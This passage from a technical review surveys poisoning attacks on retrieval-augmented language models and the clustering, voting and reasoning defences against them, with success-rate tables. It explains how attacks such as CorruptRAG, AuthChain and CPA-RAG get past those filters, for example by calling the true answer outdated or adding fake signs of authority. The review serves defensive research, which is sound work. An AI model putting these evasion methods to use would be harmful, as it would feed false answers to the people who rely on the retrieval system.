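| Llama 3.1 | 59% | 61% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 | 74% | 76% | 96% | 93% |
| Mistral | 72% | 72% | 91% | 91% |

These are attack success rates on HotpotQA under Chen and colleagues' stricter counting rule. No difference exceeds three points, which is well within sampling error for 100 questions. The diverse passages did much better than PoisonedRAG against TrustRAG, a clustering filter that its developers proposed partly because voting fails when most of the retrieved passages are poisoned.

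However, B and K were both five in this experiment, so nearly all the retrieved passages were poisoned and neither defence's guarantee applied. When all five passages support the same false answer, ReliabilityRAG should find no contradictions and pass them all to the model. Attack success against it was close to the 89% to 92% measured without a defence.

RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate, but there were hardly any honest votes, so they can explain little of the reduction. The model may have relied more on its own knowledge when it saw only a list of keywords, or it may have failed to reconstruct the target answer from them. Chen and colleagues did not test either explanation.

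The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether diversity matters when clean and poisoned passages compete. A better test would retrieve ten passages and vary the number of poisoned ones from two to five. The stronger reason to expect diversity to have little effect is that neither method compares the passages' embeddings.

Making passages more diverse could still lose an attacker votes indirectly, if the retriever returns fewer of them. On Natural Questions, the diverse black-box passages did slightly worse than PoisonedRAG against RobustRAG, with success rates of 32%, 60% and 42% on the three models, compared with 38%, 63% and 48% for PoisonedRAG. Chen and colleagues' figures from a separate run imply that the retriever returned about 73% of the diverse passages on Natural Questions, compared with 98% on HotpotQA.

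Changing the retriever had a larger effect. Averaged over both benchmarks, poison retrieval recall for the diverse passages was 86% with Contriever and 43% with DPR. Their success rate against RobustRAG was 57% with Contriever and 39% with DPR. The retrievers also return different unpoisoned passages, so lower recall may not explain the whole drop in success.

### Reconciling conflicting evidence

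InstructRAG and Astute RAG handle disagreement without a vote. InstructRAG has the model write a rationale that separates useful evidence from noise before it answers. Astute RAG has the model write down information from its training that is relevant to the question, and combines this with the retrieved passages. Neither method sets a fixed limit on how much one passage can influence the answer.

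The performance of Astute RAG and InstructRAG varies widely between models. When Shen and colleagues put one prompt injection at the top of ten Natural Questions passages, accuracy with Llama 3.2 3B fell from 62% to 9% for Astute RAG and from 60% to 14% for InstructRAG. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell only from 59% to 58% for Astute RAG and from 55% to 49% for InstructRAG.

InstructRAG remained vulnerable to a larger number of false passages even with a stronger model. In Jiao and colleagues' HotpotQA test with GPT-4o, the attack success rate against InstructRAG rose from 27% to 87% when poisoned passages increased from three to five, while the rate against the undefended system stayed near 30%. Asking a model to explain which evidence is useful may make it rely more on the passages, even when it would have answered correctly without them.

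Among the cases here, the diverse passages had the clearest advantage against Astute RAG. On HotpotQA, Chen and colleagues' black-box attack succeeded on 63% of questions on average, compared with 48% for PoisonedRAG. Variety may not explain the difference, because one of the five passages in Chen and colleagues' attack casts doubt on evidence for the true answer, which could be particularly effective against a method that asks the model to resolve a conflict.

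### Voting among sources

The methods above let an attacker gain votes by adding more passages. In *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead consider an AI agent that consults several independent sources, such as different hospitals' private collections. Their scheme, SecureCollaRAG, borrows from Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how distributed computing systems can work correctly when some participants send false information.

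A server collects documents from all sources and links those with similar content in a graph. A trained neural network scores each document's credibility, partly from these links and partly from the past reliability of its source. A language model checks borderline documents for claims that conflict with common sense. The server discards documents with low scores and updates the reliability of each source.

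Similarity affects these scores, so an attacker might benefit from varying the documents. Wang and colleagues tested this with an Adaptive Tampering Attack, in which a language model chooses among several ways of falsifying a text, without a fixed target answer. Across four datasets and three models, the attack was more successful than PoisonedRAG against SecureCollaRAG in 11 of 12 comparisons, but less successful against RobustRAG in 11 of 12.

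The HotpotQA results are the most informative because tampering was also the stronger attack there without a defence:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None, several sources | 46–51% | 53–58% |
| RobustRAG | 40–49% | 31–33% |
| SecureCollaRAG | 12–20% | 21–23% |

One explanation is that the tampered documents made different false claims, which split the attacker's votes. Wording the same false answer differently would not have split them.

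The evidence for this is limited. Wang and colleagues count any incorrect answer as a successful attack. They describe the tampering inconsistently, once as varied in wording and meaning and once as replacing a few keywords. They also apply RobustRAG separately to the documents from each source, which is not how Xiang and colleagues designed it. SecureCollaRAG's results may be optimistic because its training data included texts produced by the same tampering attack.

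Counting sources has an advantage over counting passages. In Wang and colleagues' tests, each source returned five documents, so attackers could not increase their share by adding hundreds of passages to one collection. But the scheme assumes that fewer than half the sources are malicious and that they do not coordinate. An attacker who writes several passages for one target answer is coordinating them, and on the open web one person can publish through many accounts or sites that appear independent.

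## Filters that remove clusters of similar passages (2025)

Under a voting defence, five near-copies of one claim give the attacker five votes. Their similarity can also reveal the attack, because separate honest authors seldom write such similar passages about one narrow question. In 2025, four research teams built clustering filters based on this observation.

In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute the similarity between poisoned passages to the attacker's use of the same process to generate all the passages for a question. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) measured this similarity on MS MARCO, where the average cosine similarity was 0.976 between poisoned passages and 0.309 between honest ones. The distances that Jiao and colleagues later reported for HotpotQA imply a much narrower gap, roughly 0.94 for poisoned passages and 0.79 for honest ones. Most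 of the honest passages in Kim and colleagues' test were only loosely related to the question, which probably widened their gap. A similarity threshold that works on one collection may therefore fail on another.

### Two groups and two thresholds

Zhou and colleagues designed TrustRAG, which appeared in January 2025, for attacks that defeat voting. It takes the question and the K retrieved passages as input. Its first stage is a clustering filter:

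1. An embedding model, which need not be the retriever's own, turns each passage into a vector.
2. K-means clustering divides the vectors into two groups. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It looks for the division that minimises
$$\sum_{j=1}^{2} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert e_i - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$
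where $e_i$ is the embedding of passage $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $C_j$.
3. The filter compares the passages within a group by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.85, and by ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.25. It removes a group whose members are close in meaning and also share much of their wording.

Zhou and colleagues state both thresholds but give no exact formula for combining them.

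K-means always returns two groups, even when no passage is poisoned, so the filter needs thresholds to determine whether either group is suspicious. ROUGE-L matters most when only one passage is poisoned. K-means may group that passage with clean ones, and removing the group would discard good evidence. A poisoned passage and a clean one usually share few words in the same order, so their ROUGE-L score is low and the filter keeps the group.

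The next table gives results for Natural Questions with five retrieved passages. F1 combines the share of removed passages that are poisoned with the share of poisoned passages that the filter removes. A perfect score is 100.

| Poisoned passages injected | F1 with ROUGE-L | F1 without | Honest passages kept with ROUGE-L | Honest passages kept without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 85.0% | 52.6% |
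| 1 | 3.1 | 35.8 | 86.2% | 54.8% |
| 2 | 84.9 | 64.4 | 89.0% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 91.5% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 5 | 97.5 | 91.3 | – | – |

The filter needs at least two poisoned passages to work. It almost always lets a single one through, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave that case to the second stage. When there was no attack, the filter without ROUGE-L kept only about half the honest passages, as one would expect if it always discarded one of the two groups. Adding ROUGE-L raised this to 85% on Natural Questions, 82% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS MARCO. Removing the other 15% to 29% can still reduce accuracy.

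In the second stage, the language model first writes a short text about the question from its training, or writes that it doesn't know. It then reads this text alongside the remaining passages, collects the information they agree on, and drops passages that are irrelevant, contradictory or written as instructions to a model. Finally, it compares the collected information with its own knowledge and answers from whichever it judges more reliable. The whole procedure takes about twice as long as an undefended system, while the clustering filter alone adds 30% to 40%.

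The main test used Mistral Nemo 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o on three benchmarks. The system retrieved five passages, and the attacker injected one to five. With five injected and no defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 66% to 99% of questions. With TrustRAG, it succeeded on 1% to 8% when the attacker injected two or more passages, and on 4% to 18% when the attacker injected one.

Zhou and colleagues left the copied question out of the poisoned passages in these tests. The retriever found almost all of the poisoned passages on HotpotQA but fewer than half on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, as in the original PoisonedRAG tests of the false text alone. Zhou and colleagues label five injected passages a poison rate of 100%, which overstates the attack on Natural Questions and MS MARCO.

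### Removing the poison or answering from memory

TrustRAG reduces attack success in two stages. The first filters the false claim out of the prompt, and the second lets the model override the passages with what it learned in training. The second stage produces a correct answer only if training or an unpoisoned passage supplied it.

Zhou and colleagues tested each stage alone. The figures below are accuracy, then attack success rate, for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

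| Defence | 1 injected | 2 injected | 5 injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26%, 73% | 4%, 93% | 2%, 98% |
| Clustering filter only | 43%, 50% | 62%, 2% | 67%, 6% |
| Second stage only | 69%, 18% | 63%, 28% | 55%, 39% |
| Both | 82%, 9% | 83%, 1% | 83%, 2% |

With two poisoned passages, the filter alone cut attack success from 93% to 2%, and the second stage raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. With one poisoned passage, the filter did much less, and the second stage provided most of the protection. The same model answered 70% of these questions correctly without retrieval, so it could often rely on what it already knew.

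One of the paper's worked cases shows how little retrieval may contribute after filtering. The question is how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had, and the correct answer is four. The filter removes two poisoned passages that give the answer as five. The three that remain concern a comedy sketch about the series, the effect of pepper spray on the eye, and the labelling of pepper spray, whose active ingredient is also abbreviated to OC. The model generates the correct answer from memory and discards all three passages as irrelevant. It then rates the "external information" as trustworthy because it matches the model's own answer. By this point the external information is only a copy of what the model wrote from memory, so the check would also have confirmed a wrong answer.

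HotpotQA gives a more extreme example. With five passages injected, 99% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, and the filter reduced the poisoned share to 1%. There was almost no honest evidence to put in their place, yet Mistral Nemo still answered 75% of the questions correctly. Those answers must have come almost entirely from training. (The model scored only 57% when Zhou and colleagues asked it the questions without retrieval. They don't explain the difference, but the defence gives the model different instructions.)

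If the defence depends on memory, larger models should do better in this setting, and they did. TrustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA with five injected passages was 41% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 57% with 3 billion, 67% with 8 billion and 81% with 70 billion. Attack success was low for all of them, at 13%, 5%, 4% and 1%. Models with low attack success rates can therefore still differ widely in how often they give the user the right answer.

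Operators often add retrieval because the model doesn't know the answer, for example when the documents are private or recent. Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing this case with RAMDocs, a benchmark about people and things that share a name, on which accuracy without retrieval was only 5.8%. With Llama 3.3 70B, TrustRAG answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.6% for undefended retrieval. On RedditQA, which contains factual errors from real Reddit posts, TrustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy from 27.3% to 72.2%. The smaller gain on RAMDocs would be expected if TrustRAG's gains elsewhere came largely from the model's memory, but the benchmarks differ in other ways too, and neither includes a coordinated group of poisoned passages.

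### Catching a single passage with bait

Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *EcoSafeRAG* (May 2025), object to defences that consult the model's memory, because retrieval is meant to supply what the memory lacks. They also try to catch a lone poisoned passage, a problem TrustRAG's filter leaves open because such a passage has nothing to form a cluster with. They add "bait", texts written to resemble attacks, so that the passage has neighbours.

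The method works on sentences:

1. The system retrieves up to 100 passages and splits them into sentences, merging very short ones with a neighbour. The context of a sentence is the rest of its passage.
2. A second embedding model measures the similarity of each sentence $s$ to the question $q$. A sentence becomes a candidate if
$$\mathrm{sim}(s, q) \ge \tau \cdot \max_{s'} \mathrm{sim}(s', q),$$
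where the operator chooses the fraction $\tau$.
3. The system also marks for removal every sentence whose similarity to the question is 0.92 or more.
4. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups the candidates' contexts together with the bait. DBSCAN joins texts that have enough neighbours within a set distance, here 0.6, and labels isolated texts as noise.
5. The system marks all the candidates if their contexts show too little variety, such as when five or fewer candidates fall into one cluster or when all the candidates fall into just two. Otherwise it marks those that share a cluster with bait.
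6. The system removes the marked sentences along with the rest of their passages. It fills the prompt with the remaining sentences, most similar first, up to a limit of roughly 260 or 450 tokens depending on the model.

DBSCAN would normally label a lone malicious passage as noise. Yao and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to four and include each kind of bait four times, so that the bait forms its own cluster and a similar passage can join it. The clusters should rarely include legitimate passages, because the bait does not resemble ordinary text.

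Yao and colleagues tested EcoSafeRAG on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with three models. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, an attack with five PoisonedRAG passages succeeded on 85% of questions without a defence, 4% with TrustRAG's clustering filter and 0% with EcoSafeRAG. With one poisoned passage, the success rates were 58%, 48% and 0%. Accuracy with EcoSafeRAG was about 70% in both cases, above the undefended system's 64% without an attack.

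These results provide little information about the bait. The 0.92 threshold catches the copied question in PoisonedRAG's black-box passages, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it is "highly effective at eliminating poison attacks on its own". It removes very little honest evidence, since only 10 of 33,779 honest MS MARCO sentences exceeded it.

Yao and colleagues switched this threshold off to measure the other components. Bait then clearly helped against prompt injection. For Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, it lowered the success rate of a single injected passage from 35% to 0%. But against PoisonedRAG, the method worked nearly as well without bait. A copied question scores so highly that few other sentences qualify as candidates, so the variety check alone can remove the poisoned passage.

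The bait's content also suggests that it would do little against false factual claims. Its four types are emotional pressure, a forced choice between two bad outcomes, an appeal to role-play, and an instruction to ignore other text. A short description that puts Macungie in the wrong county resembles none of these. Bait aimed at false answers would have to resemble the attacker's passages but not honest ones on the same subject, which is much harder. Yao and colleagues list dependence on known attack patterns as a limitation.

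Retrieving 100 passages may be the more useful idea for an operator who does not want to rely on the model's memory. TrustRAG's filter can remove every passage from a list of five, but EcoSafeRAG can remove five poisoned passages and still have up to 95 others to fill the prompt. The larger pool also complicates the accuracy comparison. The undefended system's prompt was about 1,300 tokens, far too short for 100 passages, so EcoSafeRAG had both a filter and more text to choose from.

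### Requiring two reasons to remove a passage

A cluster of similar passages may be several legitimate accounts of the same fact. *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, October 2025) proposed to protect such clusters by removing a passage only if two different tests flag it as suspicious.

The first test again uses K-means, but on the document collection before the system selects its K passages. It flags a passage if its cosine similarity to the centre of its cluster exceeds a threshold. (The printed formula has the inequality the other way round and would flag passages far from the centre. This appears to be a misprint, since the explanation beside it describes removing those too close to the centre.)

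For the second test, a language model extracts from each passage the people, places and things it mentions, the relations between them, and the passage's apparent purpose. The people, places and things become points in a graph, and the relations become lines between them. A language model compares a written description of this graph with graphs from a small set of hand-checked documents and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. A low score counts against the passage. Si and colleagues expect honest passages to produce well-connected graphs, while a false answer tends to be poorly connected to the other facts in its passage. They illustrate this with a question about the French pilot who flew the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc*.

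If $\mathcal{D}_{\text{cluster}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{semantic}}$ are the sets of passages that the two tests flag, the system removes only

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{cluster}} \cap \mathcal{D}_{\text{semantic}}.$$

The filter removes a passage only if it fails both tests, which should save legitimate passages that happen to resemble each other. Si and colleagues say that the semantic test can find poisoned passages that escape clustering, but under this rule it cannot remove them. An attacker can therefore evade the filter by spreading the poisoned passages far enough apart to pass the clustering test.

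The system then checks the retrieved passages for conflicts. The language model extracts the same three kinds of information and judges whether each passage fits the question, the other passages and the model's own knowledge. SeCon-RAG therefore relies on the model's knowledge here, as TrustRAG does, and its correct answers could come from that knowledge or from the passages.

Si and colleagues tested the system on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and reported higher accuracy and lower attack success than earlier defences. Building the graphs probably takes a lot of computation. Taken literally, the method calls a language model for every passage in the collection, which would mean millions of calls for these benchmarks, so a practical system would probably have to apply it to a shortlist of passages. The operator also needs the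 hand-checked documents, which have to be similar enough to honest passages on other questions for the comparison to be useful.

### Estimating how many passages to remove

The last of the four defences, RAGDefender, dates from November 2025 and makes no extra calls to a language model. Kim and colleagues designed it to run on an ordinary processor and to work even when most of the retrieved passages are poisoned. It first estimates how many passages are poisoned, and then which ones.

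Let $n$ be the number of retrieved passages. For questions that a single passage can answer, the filter makes the estimate as follows:

1. Agglomerative clustering divides the passages into two groups. This method starts with each passage in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Let $n_{\min}$ be the size of the smaller final group.
2. The filter finds the five most important terms in the retrieved set using TF-IDF, a score that rises when a word is frequent in a passage and falls when many other passages contain it.
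3. It counts the passages that contain more than half of these terms. If $N_{\text{terms}}$ is that count, the estimated number of poisoned passages is
$$N_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} n_{\min} & \text{if } N_{\text{terms}} \le n/2, \\ n - n_{\min} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Kim and colleagues count keywords to judge whether the poisoned passages are the minority or the majority. They treat widespread use of the same terms as a sign that most passages are poisoned, because an attacker has to repeat certain words to match the question and state the target answer.

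When a question combines several facts, as in HotpotQA, the unpoisoned evidence comes from passages on different subjects and may not form one group. For these questions, the filter computes each passage's mean and median similarity to all the others. It treats a passage as poisoned if its mean exceeds the average of the means and its median exceeds the median of the medians. Kim and colleagues chose which of the two rules to use based on the benchmark, but a live system would need some way to recognise the type of question.

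Either rule only supplies a number. To pick out the passages, the filter takes the most similar pairs in the whole retrieved set, using as many pairs as $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages could form among themselves:

$$N_{\text{pairs}} = \max\left(1, \frac{N_{\text{adv}}(N_{\text{adv}}-1)}{2}\right).$$

Each passage's score is then the sum of its squared similarities over the selected pairs that include it, with the squares of negative similarities subtracted. The filter removes the $N_{\text{adv}}$ passages with the highest scores.

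In the Macungie example, suppose clustering puts the five poisoned passages in one group and the four honest ones and the apartment listings in the other. Both groups have five members, so the estimate is five whatever the keyword count. Five passages form ten pairs, and if the ten most similar pairs are all between poisoned passages, the filter removes exactly those five. If clustering instead puts the apartment page alone in one group and the other nine passages in the second, the keyword test could indicate a poisoned majority, since most of the nine probably contain "Macungie" and "County" because of their subject. The estimate would then be nine, and the filter would remove all the honest evidence about the borough.

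In their main test, Kim and colleagues assumed that the retriever returns every poisoned passage, which favours the attacker, but also at least one honest passage, which helps the defence somewhat. Each question from Natural Questions and MS MARCO came with one passage that contained the answer and several loosely related ones. They added one to six poisoned passages for each honest one.

On Natural Questions, with four poisoned passages per honest one, three attacks each succeeded on 3% of questions when GPT-4o used RAGDefender. The attacks were PoisonedRAG, one that introduces typing errors into passages, and one that uses misleading text from a language model. Against RobustRAG, they succeeded on 84%, 55% and 54% of questions, respectively. Filtering with RAGDefender and answering took an average of 0.77 seconds per question across six models, compared with 9.6 seconds for RobustRAG.

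At the same ratio, Kim and colleagues replaced the clustering method while keeping the rest of the filter. These are PoisonedRAG's success rates on Natural Questions:

| Model | Agglomerative | K-means | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5% | 15% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 10% | 32% |
| Average of six models | 6% | 16% | 44% |

Kim and colleagues explain that K-means works best when groups are roughly spherical and does less well when they differ in size or shape. The groups here differed in size, with 20 poisoned passages and five honest ones. DBSCAN may have done badly because it can return any number of groups, but the estimate needs exactly two. The comparison does not show that RAGDefender is better than TrustRAG or EcoSafeRAG, because they use K-means and DBSCAN, respectively, with different rules for deciding what to remove.

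The estimate is essential to the result. With six poisoned passages per honest one, attack success averaged 34% when the filter used only the grouping stage, 52% when it used only the ranking of pairs, and 5% when it used both. In the ranking-only test, however, Kim and colleagues set the filter to remove half the passages. At this ratio, 30 of the 35 passages were poisoned, so at least 12 poisoned passages would remain even with a perfect ranking.

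RAGDefender filters passages without using the model's own knowledge, so it is a cleaner test of removal than TrustRAG, but the model that writes the answer can still draw on that knowledge. In the main test, GPT-4o's accuracy was 73% to 75% with four poisoned passages per honest one. GPT-4o answered 76% of Natural Questions correctly without retrieval in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so its accuracy with RAGDefender doesn't prove that any honest evidence survived. The results for LLaMA-7B are more informative, since a small model presumably has less knowledge to draw on. It answered 83% of MS MARCO questions correctly at the same ratio, which would be surprising if the filter had usually removed the passage with the answer.

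The filter removed some honest passages. With 20 poisoned passages and five honest ones, it estimated an average of 21.4 poisoned passages. It removes as many as it estimates, so it must have removed at least 1.4 honest passages per question on average. Kim and colleagues also report a detection rate of 94%. If that is the share of poisoned passages removed, the filter removed about 2.6 of the five honest ones. It also removes at least one passage from a clean list, because the smaller group is never empty. On Natural Questions without an attack, the filter lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2% and left the other models' accuracy unchanged, perhaps because the passage it discarded was usually irrelevant.

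The defence was also much less effective in BlendedRAG, which combines several kinds of search and was one of three more elaborate RAG systems tested. With LLaMA-7B and six poisoned passages per honest one, average attack success fell only from 90% to 62% in BlendedRAG, compared with a fall from 64% to 13% in Self-RAG.

### Attackers who try to avoid the cluster

All of these filters depend on the injected passages being similar, which attackers can change. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having a language model vary the meaning, reasoning and style of the PoisonedRAG passages. The table gives their results for Mistral Nemo with five injected passages. The ordinary passages are the version without a copy of the question.

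| Benchmark and passages | Poisoned share retrieved | Poisoned share after filter | Attack success, second stage only | Attack success, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 98.6% | 1.0% | 28% | 4% |
| HotpotQA, varied | 87.6% | 50.0% | 22% | 18% |
| MS MARCO, ordinary | 36.0% | 7.0% | 12% | 4% |
| MS MARCO, varied | 20.2% | 17.0% | 10% | 7% |

On HotpotQA, the clustering filter removed nearly all of the ordinary attack's passages, but the varied attack's passages still made up half of the evidence. Adding the filter to the second stage lowered the varied attack's success by only four points, compared with 24 for the ordinary attack. On MS MARCO, variety was a disadvantage for the attacker because the retriever returned far fewer of the varied passages.

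Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker faces a trade-off, since only very similar passages can mislead the model and the filter catches those. The HotpotQA figures support only part of this. Against the second stage alone, the varied passages were almost as misleading as the ordinary ones, at 22% compared with 28%. Attack success was held down to 18% mostly by the model's own knowledge, and they did not repeat the test on questions whose answers the model could not know. They also varied the passages only by instructing the model that wrote them, without measuring the similarity between passages and pushing it below the filter's thresholds.

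Kim and colleagues tested an attacker who deliberately lowers the cosine similarity between poisoned passages. On MS MARCO, with two poisoned passages per legitimate one, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions without a defence and 15% with RAGDefender. With RAGDefender in place, replacing words with synonyms succeeded on 12% of questions, rewriting the sentence structure on 8%, and combining the methods on 13%. Ordinary PoisonedRAG passages succeeded against it on 4% to 10% of questions at the same ratio, depending on the model, so lowering the cosine similarity probably helped the attacker slightly.

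Kim and colleagues do not report how far the attacker lowered the similarity. Rewording a passage barely changes its embedding, so the synonym and sentence-structure attacks probably left the cluster largely intact. In a further test on Natural Questions, the attacker used several groups of passages, each promoting a different false answer, with ten poisoned passages for every honest one. The filter cut the success rate from 99% to 18%, but each group was still tightly clustered and therefore easy to find. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work and note that the filter's performance can become inconsistent when the system retrieves more than ten passages.

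Yao and colleagues tested EcoSafeRAG with different numbers of poisoned passages and three types of attack, but not against an attacker who knew about the filter. They set the similarity threshold at 0.92 partly to leave a margin for attackers who reword the copied question. An attacker could also leave the question out, as Zhou and colleagues did, which on HotpotQA barely reduces how often the poisoned passages are retrieved. Such passages would probably fall below the threshold, leaving the system to depend on the variety check and on bait that imitates a different kind of attack.

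## Attacks with fewer passages or more varied wording (2025 to 2026)

Clustering filters work when the passages an attacker adds for one question resemble each other. Attackers can make clustering harder by adding only one passage, varying the wording of several, or splitting a false claim between two. But honest passages can outnumber a single false one, reworded passages may still mean the same thing, and a split claim fails if the retriever misses either half.

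### One passage that calls the true answer outdated

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced CorruptRAG in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It limits the attacker to one passage per question. They argue that PoisonedRAG needs its passages to outnumber those supporting the true answer, which takes more effort and makes detection more likely.

A CorruptRAG passage begins with a copy of the question, as in the black-box version of PoisonedRAG. It then describes the true answer as outdated and presents the target answer as the latest finding. The attacker must therefore know the true answer, but needs no access to the collection, the retriever's gradients or the language model. Most PoisonedRAG passages only support the false answer, whereas a CorruptRAG passage is also written to discredit the genuine passages retrieved with it. In a second version,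 a language model rewrites the passage as a more natural statement, so that it may also affect related questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on three benchmarks, with five retrieved passages. One CorruptRAG passage succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 48% to 83% for one PoisonedRAG passage. A prompt injection, which instructs the model to give the target answer, succeeded on 64% to 95% but was much easier to detect. On Natural Questions, a language model used to detect injected instructions flagged 95% of the prompt injections. It flagged only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages, fewer than the 20% of clean texts it flagged in the same test.

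The single poisoned passage competed with fewer relevant passages than the retrieval depth suggests. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five passages for 50 unpoisoned Natural Questions queries, and for most queries it found fewer than three relevant. They also tested a defence that supplies additional correct evidence. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but the two versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded on 80% and 81% of questions.

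### One passage with its own evidence

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that also uses a single passage but does not copy the question into it. A language model first identifies what the question asks for, the people and things it mentions, and how they are related. It then writes a passage that covers all of these and leads to the target answer. A second model checks for missing links and sends the passage back for revision, which took 1.3 rounds on average. Finally, the attacker adds signs of authority, such as a recent date and the backing of a suitable institution.

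The chain of evidence makes the passage match every part of the question, which helps it get retrieved. It should also make the passage more convincing than genuine passages that each contain only part of the answer. The signs of authority are meant to override what the model learned in training.

With one passage among five retrieved, AuthChain succeeded on an average of 87% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of MS MARCO questions and 78% of Natural Questions across six models. PoisonedRAG averaged 60%, 45% and 56%. The retriever found 91% to 98% of AuthChain's passages and 93% to 100% of PoisonedRAG's, so AuthChain's advantage came from how the models used the passages. AuthChain's two components, the evidence chain and the authority text, were much weaker when used separately. On MS MARCO, for example, they succeeded on 57% and 58% of questions respectively.

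Both papers include results for GPT-4o:

| One poisoned passage, five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG in Zhang and colleagues | 52% | 67% | 61% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 89% | 84% | 85% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| PoisonedRAG in Chang and colleagues | 44% | 54% | 25% |
| AuthChain | 81% | 88% | 84% |

The two figures for PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO differ by 36 points, although both teams used the Contriever retriever. Zhang and colleagues drew their own sample of questions, while Chang and colleagues used the original PoisonedRAG set, and the poisoned texts probably differed too. An attack's lead over PoisonedRAG therefore depends a lot on who ran the baseline. On GPT-4o, CorruptRAG and AuthChain look about equally effective, and both come close to PoisonedRAG's 2024 results with five passages. Both teams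 also tested GPT-3.5, where CorruptRAG succeeded 86% to 94% of the time on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, compared with 74% for AuthChain.

### Outnumbered, but not always outvoted

A separate experiment in *One Shot Dominance* measured how attack success changes as correct documents are added alongside false ones. Chang and colleagues chose 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. They replaced the answer in genuine documents with a false one, and added signs of authority to a second version of each. They mixed the false documents with correct ones in different proportions. The table gives attack success rates.

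| Share of documents that are correct | GPT-3.5: plain | GPT-3.5: with authority | GPT-4o: plain | GPT-4o: with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 37.6% | 71.7% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| Two-thirds | 14.5% | 52.1% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| Three-quarters | 7.6% | 47.0% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

When three-quarters of the documents were correct, adding the signs of authority to a false document raised its success rate against GPT-4o from almost zero to nearly half. This happened even though the model could already answer the question correctly. Adding correct passages is therefore a much weaker defence against text with these signs than against PoisonedRAG.

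In this test, the model read all the documents together. If it answered from each passage separately, as in the voting defences, a claim that the true answer is outdated could not affect how it reads the other passages, and the attacker would get one vote. Neither paper tested such a defence. It would also need enough honest votes, because under RobustRAG's default settings, a keyword from a single passage stays on the list when five or fewer passages produce an answer.

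Chang and colleagues tested InstructRAG and Astute RAG, which are designed to reconcile conflicting evidence. AuthChain's average success fell considerably, to between 39% and 46% with InstructRAG and between 29% and 41% with Astute RAG, depending on the benchmark. It was still much more effective than PoisonedRAG, which averaged 29% to 36% with InstructRAG and 8% to 16% with Astute RAG. These figures use the looser counting rule, so some responses counted as successes may also have given the true answer.

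A clustering filter has no group to find in CorruptRAG or AuthChain attacks, unless it adds comparison texts of its own, like EcoSafeRAG's bait. A filter that looks for text that almost repeats the question would probably catch CorruptRAG, but not AuthChain.

Because a single passage has to change the answer on its own, it contains features that a detector might look for, such as a dispute over the true answer or an institutional endorsement. But good documents also cite institutions and connect their facts. When Chang and colleagues restructured honest documents to resemble AuthChain's evidence chains, average accuracy rose from 80% to 88% with half the documents false. A filter that penalised this structure would therefore remove some of the most useful honest evidence. They suggest looking instead for the same style of endorsement across many submissions. If an attacker adds one passage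 for each of 100 questions, the passages may form a cluster across the collection even though each question has only one.

### Varied wording without a check on the whole set

CPA-RAG keeps the usual budget of five passages and tries to make them more natural and less repetitive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CPA-RAG*, draw at random on several prompts and on four families of language model: GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model may rewrite the output of another. The attacker keeps a candidate if it leads a model to the target answer and if it is close enough to the question. To estimate closeness without access to the real retriever, the attacker averages the scores of three public ones:

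$$\sum_{j} w_j \, \mathrm{Sim}_j(p', Q) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Sim}(Q \oplus p,\, Q).$$

Here $p'$ is the rewritten passage, $p$ is the earlier draft and $w_j$ is the weight of retriever $j$. The right-hand side is the score the draft would get if it began with a copy of the question, so the rewritten passage must match the question about as well as a PoisonedRAG passage does.

Neither condition compares one poisoned passage with another, so five similar candidates could all pass. The second condition also limits how much the candidates can differ, because passages very close to the question cannot be far from each other.

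With five passages retrieved, CPA-RAG's average success rate across eight models was 95% on Natural Questions, compared with 90% for black-box PoisonedRAG. The two attacks had equal rates on HotpotQA and were within a percentage point of each other on MS MARCO. With ten passages retrieved, CPA-RAG led by three to six points. Using several generators helped the passages work on other models. Against GPT-4o on Natural Questions, passages from a single generator succeeded on 51% to 62% of questions, while the full method reached 92%. Li and colleagues also report misleading a commercial RAG service on Alibaba's BaiLian platform.

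They describe the text as well concealed, on the basis of measures such as these:

| | Perplexity | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 49 | 0.16 |
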